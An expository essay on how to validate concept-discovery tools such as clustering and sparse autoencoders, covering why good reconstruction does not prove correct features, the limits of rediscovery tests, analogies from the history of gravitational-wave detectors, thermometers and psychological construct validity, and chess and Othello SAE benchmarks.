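# Validating tools for finding unknown concepts against concepts humans already expected

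## What discovery tools do and why they are hard to check

A discovery tool is an unsupervised method that searches a dataset, or the inside of a neural network, for candidate concepts without a list of what to look for. A concept is a property that an input may or may not have, such as "mentions a dog" or "asks the reader for money", whether or not anyone has a word for it. Researchers can use these tools to ask which properties of a headline go with many clicks, which symptoms in medical records go with a bad outcome, or what a language model represents while it adds two numbers.

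Validating a discovery tool means showing that its candidates correspond to something real and that it does not miss too much. Researchers usually test this with concepts they already expected. They hide a set of labels, run the tool, and check whether the labelled concepts appear in its output. But discovery tools are meant to find concepts that researchers did not expect, and success with the expected ones may not carry over to those.

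### Supervised methods and discovery tools

A supervised method starts from a concept that a person has specified. To build a spam filter, an engineer labels emails as spam or not spam and trains a classifier on them. The result is easy to check because the engineer can hold back some of the labeled emails and count how often the classifier agrees with their labels. A discovery tool starts from the same emails without the labels and returns groups or properties that nobody specified in advance.

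Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish tasks by whether concepts are the input or the output. Asking "Does this text mention dogs?" takes a concept as input, while asking what makes people click on headlines produces concepts as output. They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it beforehand as the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may understand surprise but not know that it predicts clicks.

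Clustering is the simplest example of a discovery tool. A clustering algorithm divides data into groups of similar points and numbers the groups. Fränti (2026) points out in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* that these numbers are arbitrary. Cluster 3 has no built-in connection to any class a person had in mind, and the number of clusters may differ from the number of classes. Anyone scoring the clusters against labels must therefore first decide which cluster goes with which label.

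Even then, the labels may describe the wrong division. An algorithm that groups animal photographs by background (sea, grass, snow) has found a real division of the data, but it will get a low score if the result is compared with species names. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) argues from three case studies that class labels are not a sound reference for clusters. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) reports that, in one benchmark collection, very few datasets had any clustering that even slightly resembled the supplied labels. It attributes this mostly to the labels, though some of the datasets may have no clusters to find. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, goes further, arguing that the "true" clusters depend on what the clustering is for, so researchers should say which idea of truth they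 are using.

### Activations, directions and superposition

The other main example comes from research on the inside of language models. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it turns each token into a long list of numbers called an activation. The list defines a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension for each number.

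The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because one unit of a large language model typically responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look at directions in the activation space instead. The *linear representation hypothesis* is that a network represents each feature, a variable the network uses, as a direction, and that the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of the directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

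How far the hypothesis holds is an open question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models represent in a circle. The weak version has much support, but evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or models.

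Lee and colleagues also describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers tried to read the board from its activations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained with labels to detect one specified concept. Probes for "black stone" and "white stone" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone", from the viewpoint of the player to move, reached 99%. The network did represent the board as directions in its activations, but a researcher who tested only for the two colours could have concluded that it did not.

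A network may also have more features than dimensions. A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to each other. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can represent more than *m* features by letting their directions overlap, which they called superposition. They trained networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap causes interference, because an active feature also produces a weak signal along the directions of others, but this does little harm if features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about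 how much of this carries over to real networks, but superposition has become the standard reason for using tools that can return more directions than the space has dimensions.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites each activation of the model being studied as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. A latent is only a candidate for a feature of the model, but many papers blur this distinction by calling latents "features".

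In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list $z$ of latent values, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when one latent is active, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction which that latent adds to the sum. The vectors $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

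$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The right-hand term is the sum of the latent values times a constant λ, which pushes most of them to zero. A common variant, TopK, drops this penalty and keeps only the *k* largest latents for each input. Papers report the average number of active latents as L0. Training uses no labels, so someone must describe the latents afterwards, usually by having a language model compare texts that activate a latent strongly with texts that do not.

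A small case from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, shows how this can work. Take three features in a plane, with directions of length 1 at angles of 120° to one another:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = (-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}), \quad w_3 = (-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$$

Suppose the SAE's encoder and decoder both use these same three directions, with all offsets at zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The encoder takes its dot product with each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1. ReLU removes the two negative numbers, which are interference, and the decoder returns (2, 0) exactly, even though three features share two dimensions.

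This depends on only one feature being active at a time. If the first two are both active with strength 1, the encoder computes ½, ½ and −1, so the SAE identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three are active with equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none is active. No tool can distinguish those two cases using only the activation.

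### Why a good fit does not show that the features are right

Reconstruction error and sparsity are attractive scores because anyone can compute them for any network without labels, but neither shows that the latents match the network's features.

An SAE with four latents pointing right, up, left and down also reconstructs every point in the plane above without error, and the same cross works when rotated by any angle. No such cross contains more than one of the three true directions. Sparsity helps here, because the cross generally needs two latents for an input that the true dictionary covers with one. But limiting the number of active latents is not enough in general. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs perfectly reconstruct data that vary along a single line once two or more latents may be active. A pair of latents can lean away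 from the line on opposite sides so that their sideways parts cancel. Two such SAEs can use directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

Rewarding sparsity can also lead an SAE to learn the wrong latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of features where one implies the other, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1. With one latent for each, the token "short" needs two active latents, with values that sum to 2. An SAE can instead learn a latent for "short" that points halfway between the two directions, and switch off the "starts with S" latent on that word. The reconstruction is still exact, but only one latent is active, with a value of about 1.41, so the loss is lower even though the "starts with S" latent misses a word it should detect. Chanin and colleagues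 trained an SAE on four artificial features, and it recovered all four when they were independent. When one feature depended on another, a latent failed to activate in the same way. They then found this fault in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all.

Ordinary correlation between features can lead an SAE to mix them together if it has too few active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average, and compared two SAEs limited to 5 active latents. One contained the 50 true directions and had a reconstruction error of 4.88. The other, trained normally, mixed correlated features together and had an error of 2.73. Researchers often choose between SAE designs by plotting error against sparsity, and on that plot the correct SAE would have looked worse. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE of unlimited width can even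 reconstruct perfectly without capturing any structure, by placing a latent at every point of the space and activating one at a time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct its data well without recovering the true features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that if two features always occur together, reconstruction cannot separate them without a further assumption, because a single latent for their sum fits the data just as well. The problem also arises outside specially constructed cases. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 SAEs with very low error recovered all 256 true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four SAE designs reconstructed well but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features.

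A bad score is still informative, because an SAE that cannot reconstruct the activations has lost information that may have mattered. The training objective can also work. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed an SAE 11 active latents, matching the true average number of active features, it learned all 50 features exactly. Nobody knows the true average in a real network, and their proposed method for estimating it also rests on evidence from generated data.

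### The circularity

If fit cannot show whether a tool has found the true features, the natural next step is to compare its output with a list of them. No such list exists for a real network, and anyone who had a complete one would not need the tool. As Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) write of the true features in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, "finding them is the reason we use SAEs in the first place."

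Researchers usually get round this with a partial list. In a rediscovery test, they choose some concepts that a good tool ought to find, label data for them, hide the labels from the tool, and check whether its output matches them. Gao and colleagues did this with 61 labelled datasets, and noted that the score rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A list of labelled concepts contains only what people thought of, found worth labelling and knew how to label. The tool's purpose is to find unlisted concepts, which are real but absent from the list. Some of these may be hard to recognise even when found. Elhage and colleagues imagine that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, relies on some chemical structure that no human at first understands, and a list drawn up beforehand could not include that structure.

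Makelov and colleagues score SAEs against attributes that people chose. They concede that this may overlook a useful dictionary built on other concepts, but argue that the attributes people notice are the ones people want to read and control. This is a good answer for someone who wants to control a model, but a weak one for someone who wants to find concepts in it that nobody has noticed. Suppose a tool recovers 90 of 100 labelled concepts. To conclude that it also recovers about 90% of the unlabelled ones, a researcher needs a reason to think the tool finds both kinds equally easily, and the test does not provide one.

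### The order of work

Validation is still possible despite this circularity, but the order of the steps matters. A validator who starts from a convenient score tends to end up with whatever claim that score supports.

Checking a tool starts with stating a specific claim, because "the tool works" is too vague to test. It could mean that the tool has a high recovery rate (the share of real features of a given kind that it finds) or a low false discovery share (the share of its reported features that correspond to nothing real). It could also be a claim about a single latent. Shi and colleagues grade claims by depth, from the claim that an activation carries information about a feature, to the claim that a method has identified the feature's direction, to the claim that the network uses the feature in its computation. A deeper claim can be false even when the evidence for a shallower one is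 strong.

Next, the validator chooses tests that could show the claim is wrong. Testing a claim about recovery requires ground truth, which is a complete list of features that someone knows because they built the system. Without ground truth, the validator needs at least some planted features, which a researcher has added to natural data or a trained model. Testing a claim about one latent doesn't require a list of features.

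The tests also need checking. A null control does this by running the whole procedure on scrambled data or with a deliberately broken tool. If the score stays high, the score was not measuring discovery.

The last step is to follow up on what the tool found, and circularity is less of a problem here. Peng and colleagues point out that once a candidate concept has a description in words, researchers can label data for it directly, without the tool. If an SAE latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protest get more clicks, they can mark which headlines are about protest and count the clicks. That count tests the hypothesis even if the latent missed half of the protest headlines.

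## When success on known concepts is evidence about unknown ones

A rediscovery test measures a tool on concepts that researchers already had, but they usually want to draw a conclusion about other concepts. Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) explicitly draw such a conclusion in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on the activations of DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabeled images, and looked for latents that matched 150 classes in everyday scenes and 10 parts of a fish's body. "Strong alignment on known concepts validates the method," they write, and they see it as a foundation for work where ground truth is missing or incomplete. Whether they are right depends on which unknown concepts they mean and how those differ from the 160 in the test.

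### Three senses of "unknown"

Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a weak sense, which includes familiar concepts that the researcher doesn't realize answer the question at hand. Such concepts are *unguessed*. In one of their examples, which compares two sizes of the language model OLMo2, SAE latents led researchers to notice that the larger model was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Anyone can understand archaic spelling, but few people would have thought to test for it.

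A concept can also be *unannotated*, meaning nobody has marked which inputs have it. Stevens and colleagues mention a bodily feature that distinguishes subspecies but isn't in any formal catalogue. Once a tool has pointed out such a feature, a biologist can probably recognise it and label some photographs, so producing the missing labels takes only time and money.

A concept is *unconceived* when nobody has it, like the chemical structure that Elhage and colleagues imagine inside AlphaFold. No one can write labelling instructions for it in advance, and someone looking at the inputs that activate its latent may not see what they have in common.

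How strong the evidence from a rediscovery test is depends on the kind of unknown concept. An unguessed concept may already be on the list of labelled concepts. For example, "surprise" can have a labelled dataset without anyone suspecting that it predicts clicks. In that case, success on a broad list of familiar concepts is fairly direct evidence that the tool can find unguessed ones. Unannotated concepts are missing from the list, often for a reason that also affects the tool's performance, such as rarity. No one can list unconceived concepts, so a test can only use stand-ins that resemble them in some measurable way.

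Unknown concepts can also be lost after the tool has run. Peng and colleagues treat a concept as something that has a description in words. After a language model describes a latent, a language model marks which texts fit the description, and the description's score measures how well those marks match the latent's values. A latent for an unconceived concept could easily get a vague or wrong description and a low score. A researcher who discards low-scoring latents as noise would throw it away. A rediscovery test that matches latents directly to labels would not reveal this problem, because it skips the description step.

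Anyone validating a tool should name the population of concepts that their claim covers. For example, evidence could overturn the claim that "this SAE has a latent for at least half of the bodily features that distinguish these subspecies", whereas "SAEs find unknown concepts" is true if one SAE has found one concept that nobody had guessed.

### Whether failures on known concepts count

Peng and colleagues respond to studies in which simple methods beat SAEs at detecting specified concepts in text and steering a model's output towards them. They argue that these results do not count against SAEs as discovery tools, because both tasks start from a concept someone has already named.

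Their explanation of the failures supports this. An SAE's copy of an activation contains less information than the activation itself, so a classifier that works from the original has an advantage. Prompting steers language models well because developers have trained them to follow instructions. Neither fact has much to do with discovery, and the winning methods cannot replace the SAE there, since training a linear probe for basketball players, for example, requires labelled examples of basketball players.

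Peng and colleagues contrast this with hypothesis generation, where the concepts are outputs. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selected the latents that predicted an outcome such as clicks, and turned descriptions of those latents into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, including topic modelling and prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. Peng and colleagues do not claim that SAEs must fail on known concepts, and they cite some recent successes.

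Whether success on known concepts is evidence that a tool can find unknown ones depends on whether the task takes the concept as input or produces it as output. This distinction is separate from whether the concept is known, and the explanation for the SAEs' poor results depends only on the task. It applies to detection and steering, where the concept is the input. On those tasks, failure does not count against a tool's ability to find unknown concepts, and success does not count in its favour. Even if an SAE beat every probe at detecting basketball players, that would not show it can bring up a concept nobody asked for, because a classifier trained on all of its latents could do well even if no single latent corresponded to basketball players.

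A rediscovery test is different because the tool has to output the concepts. If a concept is present in the activations and the tool has no latent for it, the tool has failed at discovery, and someone without the label would have missed the concept. This failure counts against the tool even if Peng and colleagues' argument is correct. Success is likewise evidence that the tool can discover concepts.

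Failure on listed concepts can be stronger evidence than success. If the listed concepts are easier to find than the unlisted ones, the share of listed concepts a tool finds is an upper limit on the share of unlisted ones it finds. A tool that finds 30% of the listed concepts will probably find fewer of the unlisted ones, while a tool that finds 90% might find nearly all of the unlisted ones or nearly none.

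Labelled concepts can also be harder to find than unknown ones, because people may have labelled something the network does not represent. The Othello network represented "my stone" much more clearly than "black stone", so a tool with no latent for "black stone" would have scored worse on a list of the obvious concepts while describing the network correctly. Before counting a miss as a failure, a validator can train a linear probe to check whether the concept can be read from the activations.

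Peng and colleagues recommend direct follow-up checks, which protect against false candidates but don't reveal the ones the tool missed. If a researcher tests ten hypotheses about headlines and confirms eight, the result helps estimate what share of the tool's hypotheses are false. A claim about how many of the true hypotheses the tool finds needs other evidence.

### The inference as an induction

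When we use a tool's recovery rate on labelled concepts to estimate its rate on unlisted ones, we generalize from a sample to a population. In doing so, we assume that both are equally easy to find on average.

The test does not establish this premise, but there is a good argument for it. An SAE isn't trained on the list, so whether someone has labelled a concept cannot directly affect whether the SAE learns it. If labelled concepts are easier to find, it must be because they differ in some other way, such as how often they occur. Two concepts that are alike in every way that affects recovery should therefore be equally easy to find, even if only one has a label.

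This argument fails if the researchers used the labels to choose the tool. Stevens and colleagues kept labels out of training, but they chose which vision-model layer and SAE to report based on how well the latents predicted labels on the training images. They then reported scores on other images with the same 150 classes. Using separate images guards against overfitting to particular photographs, but not against choosing an SAE that happens to suit those classes. Choosing the layer and SAE with one set of concepts and reporting scores on another would remove the problem. They also used labels to pick the best of 16,384 latents for each class. Someone looking for an unannotated concept would have to notice the right latent without that help.

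Let the validator sort concepts into classes, such as common and rare. Write $l_k$ for the share of labelled concepts in class $k$ and $u_k$ for the share of unlisted concepts in it. Let $r_k$ and $s_k$ be the tool's recovery rates for the labelled and unlisted concepts of that class. If $R_L$ and $R_U$ are the overall rates, the gap between them is:

$$R_U - R_L = \sum_k (u_k - l_k)\,r_k \;+\; \sum_k u_k\,(s_k - r_k)$$

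The left-hand sum is the part of the gap that comes from a different mix of classes. The other sum comes from differences within a class, as when a rare concept with a common name is easier to find than an equally rare one without a name. The induction is safe if both sums are close to zero, or if the validator has measured and corrected for them. The sums could also cancel out, but that isn't a reliable assumption.

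Suppose a tool recovers 90% of common concepts and 10% of rare ones, whether or not they have labels. On a list of 100 labelled concepts, 90 of them common, it finds 81 common concepts and 1 rare one, for a score of 0.82. If there are also 1,000 unlisted concepts and 900 of them are rare, the tool finds 90 of the 100 common ones and 90 of the 900 rare ones, a recovery rate of 0.18. The score of 0.82 is correct for the labelled concepts, but it is too high for the unlisted ones because a much larger share of them are rare.

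The same effect can reverse a comparison between tools:

| | Recovery of common concepts | Recovery of rare concepts | Score on the list (90% common) | Recovery of unlisted concepts (90% rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Tool B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

A researcher who chose between the tools by their scores on the listed concepts would pick Tool A, which finds about a third as many of the unlisted concepts as Tool B.

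Reporting the rates for common and rare concepts separately would reveal the problem, but the validator needs enough rare concepts to estimate their rate. One success in ten rare concepts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45%. Even if the rate for common concepts is exactly 90%, recovery of the unlisted population could then be anywhere from 9% to 49%.

The validator also has to know what share of the unlisted concepts is rare, but nobody can count unlisted concepts. If $q$ is the share that is common, Tool A recovers $0.1 + 0.8q$ of the unlisted concepts. With no information about $q$, the validator can conclude only that this fraction is between 0.1 and 0.9.

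For 45% of the 150 scene classes, Stevens and colleagues' best SAE had a latent with an average precision of at least 0.3. (Average precision measures how well a latent ranks inputs that have the concept above those that lack it, with 1 being perfect.) K-means, a standard clustering method, reached that threshold for only 3% of the classes. In the fish test, the SAE reached it for nine of the ten body parts. The SAE recovered body parts that covered many image patches more reliably than rare ones. Stevens and colleagues conclude that a search for rare structures may need more data, targeted sampling or new algorithms. This weakens their statement that success on known concepts validates the method, because a new trait that distinguishes two subspecies may be small and uncommon, and the fins and heads in their test were mostly neither. Elsewhere they call rediscovery a prerequisite for discovery,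 and their evidence supports that more modest claim well.

Frequency is the easiest difference to measure between known and unknown concepts, but they can also differ in other ways. A feature can be weak in the activations, or it can imply another feature, which makes it prone to the absorption fault that Chanin and colleagues found. A validator can label some concepts that have these properties, or plant features that have them, and use the results to correct the score. The corrected score could still be wrong if known and unknown concepts differ in a property that nobody thought to vary.

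### The experimenter's regress

Even a careful induction starts from concepts that people recognise, and the evidence for unconceived concepts seems circular. Researchers would trust the tool if they knew its discoveries were real, but they would be relying on the tool to show that. Experimental scientists have faced this problem before.

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that his detector, a set of large aluminium bars, had vibrated in response to gravitational waves. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Either Weber's detector was picking up something else or the other detectors were not good enough. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists and described a problem he called the experimenter's regress. As Franklin (1999) summarizes it in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, a correct outcome is one that comes from a good apparatus, and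 a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. According to Collins, scientists break this circle by reaching an agreement that comes essentially from outside the experiment.

The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists can calibrate a detector with a surrogate signal, a known signal that stands in for the unknown one. In this case they could put a pulse of known energy into the bar and check whether the detector registered it. If it misses the pulses, it is a poor detector, regardless of what anyone believes about gravitational waves.

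Collins had anticipated this reply. Calibration assumes that the surrogate affects the detector in nearly the same way as the real signal would, and the physicists disagreed partly about that assumption. The critics' algorithm was better than Weber's unusual one at finding the artificial pulses, but Weber could answer that real waves might have a different shape. The critics then ran Weber's algorithm on their own data and still found nothing. They also found that Weber had reported matching signals in two laboratories' recordings that were made four hours apart, so no wave could have caused the match. As Nautilus recounts, the critics' results seemed far more credible, and by 1975 physicists had agreed that Weber's claim was unsubstantiated. Collins (2011) adds that Weber never accepted this. Physicists first detected gravitational waves in 2015, with far more sensitive instruments of another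 kind.

A rediscovery test is a calibration that uses labelled concepts as surrogate signals. When Collins objects that a surrogate may not affect the instrument as the target does, he is in effect questioning whether the condition on the induction holds. Franklin's side of the dispute shows how to answer him. Weber had suggested a specific way in which the critics' pulses might differ from real waves, and the critics tested whether that difference mattered, without proving that the pulses resembled real waves. Likewise, if someone objects that unlisted concepts are rarer than labelled ones, a validator can test the tool on rare concepts.

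Scientists can't always finish calibrating an instrument before they start measuring with it. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, argues that calibration and measurement are interrelated at the collider. The same is often true of discovery tools. For example, a researcher may choose the size of an SAE after looking at the latents it produces.

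The comparison with Weber does not hold for unguessed concepts. A physicist in 1972 could not observe a gravitational wave without a detector, but anyone can read a headline and decide whether it is about a protest, so the regress does not arise. It remains a problem for claims about what a tool has missed, and for unconceived concepts that people cannot recognise in the data without help.

### Thermometers without a prior standard

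Checking a thermometer's accuracy involves a circle of this kind, as the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang explains in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. A mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as the temperature rises. Testing this requires plotting mercury's volume against the real temperature, which requires a thermometer that people already trust. A theory of heat could settle the matter, but physicists needed thermometers to develop one.

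The choice of liquid affected a thermometer's readings. *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on Chang's book of the same name, reproduces figures for mercury, alcohol and water thermometers that agree at 0°C and 100°C. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the correct thermometer liquid by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. For a mixture that should have been at 40 degrees, on a scale where water boils at 80, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. De Luc concluded that mercury was best. But his calculated temperatures were a ground truth only if water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, and in 1808 John Dalton objected that nobody had established this.

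In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed much less theory, requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Chang calls this comparability. Mercury thermometers failed the test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) stresses that this did not prove the air thermometer correct, only more consistent than its rivals. Two types of thermometer could each have passed the test and still disagreed with each other.

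Chang describes such cases as epistemic iteration, in which people start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to investigate, and then use the results to correct it. The first standard for temperature was how warm things feel. People trusted early thermometers because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. Then they noticed that lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water, while the thermometer gives the same reading, so they began to trust the thermometer over the hand. Chang adds that iteration can reach a dead end, and scientists then have to begin again from a different starting point.

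Another of Chang's examples is closer to discovery tools. Scientists first validated electron microscopes by checking that their images matched those of light microscopes at scales both could resolve. Then they used electron microscopes to look at things too small for any light microscope. A rediscovery test is like that first comparison. If the tool succeeds where people can check it, they have a provisional reason to trust it elsewhere.

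The microscopists, however, had the advantage of moving step by step from larger objects to smaller ones, so they could watch for the point where the images became unreliable. A list of labelled concepts has no such order unless the validator gives it one. If the validator sorts the concepts by frequency, they can see how fast recovery falls as concepts get rarer and at what frequency the evidence runs out.

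Researchers can also apply a version of Regnault's test to SAEs by training the same SAE several times from different random starting points and checking whether the same latents appear each time. If they don't, no single run can give a complete and correct list of the network's features. But agreement is weaker evidence here than it was for thermometers, because the runs share a training objective and may share its faults, such as absorption.

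Agreement between unrelated methods would be stronger evidence. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) gives the example of Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin derived it from the random motion of particles in a fluid, and Robert Millikan from the electric charge on oil drops. Their methods relied on different theories and gave similar values. Isaac argues that such convergence shows a stable feature of the world, even though measurement practices develop in loops like the one Chang describes. But Isaac restricts the argument to measurements on a numerical or geometrical scale and excludes procedures that only sort things into categories, as discovery tools mostly do. Two methods are unlikely to arrive at the same precise number by accident, but two tools could much more easily produce roughly the same category, especially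 if both learned from text that people wrote.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have faced an even closer version of the problem of validation without a standard, because they measure things like anxiety that nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes this from cases where a tester has a criterion, an accepted measure of what the test should predict. For example, an employer can check whether a test predicts job performance by comparing scores with performance. When no criterion is fully adequate, the tester has to establish construct validity. A construct is an attribute that people are supposed to have and the test is supposed to reflect.

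Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the method with an imaginary Test X, which correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test could measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that scores correlate at 0.45 with how tense a student seems to other members of a fraternity, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career goals. Anxiety explains this pattern well, unlike ambition. No single result is decisive. The support comes from a network of expected relationships, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, and from the failure of rival explanations.

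The method also works well for testing the description of a single latent. If a latent represents protest, it should be active on a report of a march that never uses the word "protest", and inactive on a sentence about someone protesting that they are not hungry. Under a rival description, such as "contains the word protest", the reverse should be true.

Cronbach and Meehl also give an example of a description that fits every known case and is still wrong. A psychologist finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and similarities go together, and concludes that they all measure skill with words. Then a test with wooden blocks, in which the examiner mimes the instructions, turns out to belong to the same group. The psychologist's description had been a guess about untried tests. When a language model describes a latent from the twenty texts that activate it most strongly,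 the description is likewise a guess about other texts.

Cronbach and Meehl consider it legitimate to validate a test against a poor criterion at first and later trust the test over that criterion, which they call lifting ourselves by our bootstraps. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first won acceptance because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements of their pupils. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists trusted the test and looked for another explanation of the complaints. A list of labelled concepts can likewise serve as a temporary criterion, and researchers may later have good reason to overrule some of its labels.

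That freedom is easy to abuse, because the defender of a bad tool can blame every miss on the list. Cronbach and Meehl's account of the thermometer suggests requiring evidence beyond the disagreement itself. People came to trust mercury over their own sense of warmth because different observers got the same readings from a thermometer, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. The Othello case also meets this standard, since the evidence against the colour labels came from linear probes and not from the tool under test. Without such independent evidence, a miss should count against the tool.

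Construct validity is less suited to evaluating a whole discovery tool. Cronbach and Meehl had in mind one test and one construct, connected by years of research. An SAE can have thousands of latents, and for a concept nobody has thought of, researchers would start with almost no expected relationships to test. Checking latents one by one also doesn't show which concepts the tool missed.

Researchers can still treat "this tool recovers the network's features" as a claim and test its predictions. If it is true, the tool should recover a rare concept better when the training data contain more examples of it, find features that researchers have planted, and score much worse when the data are scrambled. Good performance on labelled concepts is another such prediction, and it is stronger evidence for the claim when the other predictions also hold. Cronbach and Meehl warn against treating such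 evidence as proof that a test "is valid". They ask researchers to state the degree of validity as definitely as they can, as a range if necessary. In one of their examples, two correlations put the share of a test's variation that reflects creativity between 36% and 84%.

Psychologists have often ignored this advice. Schimmack reports in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have used nomological networks to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

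## Scoring a tool against concepts labelled in advance

A rediscovery test needs a list of labelled concepts, a rule for deciding when the tool's output matches one of them, and reference scores that give the result a scale. The matching rule usually treats each latent as a classifier: when the latent is active, it predicts that the concept is present. Its precision *P* is the share of the inputs activating the latent that have the concept. Its recall *R* is the share of the inputs with the concept that activate the latent. Many tests combine the two into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high:

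$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Whether an F1 score is good depends on how common the concept is. A latent that is active on every input has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the concept's frequency, so its F1 is 0.67 for a concept present in half of the inputs and 0.02 for one present in 1% of them. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore worse than this baseline for the common concept but much better than it for the rare one.

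### Chess and Othello positions

In a board game, a concept such as "there is a white knight on f3" has an exact definition, so a program can label it for every position. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used such labels to test SAEs on two small language models, one trained on 16 million chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games. The game transcripts list only the moves, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the board state from its activations.

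The chess list has 768 properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. The Othello list has 128. Another chess list covers strategy, such as whether a piece is pinned. The researchers chose its entries based on their own knowledge and earlier work on a chess program. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways.

*Coverage* measures how well the best single latent detects each property. For every property *g* in the list *G*, the researchers try each latent *i* at ten thresholds *t*, from zero to 90% of the latent's highest value. They keep the best F1 and average over the list:

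$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\, \max_{i,\,t}\, F_1(\text{latent } i \text{ above threshold } t;\; g)$$

*Board reconstruction* lets latents work together. Using 1,000 games, the researchers note every property that a latent indicates with a precision of at least 95%. In 1,000 other games, they predict a piece on a square whenever at least one latent noted for it is active. They then compute the F1 of the predicted board, ignoring empty squares. These are the best scores they obtained:

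| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs reconstruct the board much better than they cover its properties. This can happen when several latents detect the same property in different positions. Suppose four latents each detect a knight on f3 as part of a different common formation. Each is active only when a knight is there, and in a different quarter of those positions. Each then has an F1 of 0.4, so coverage for this property is 0.4, even though the four together detect every such knight.

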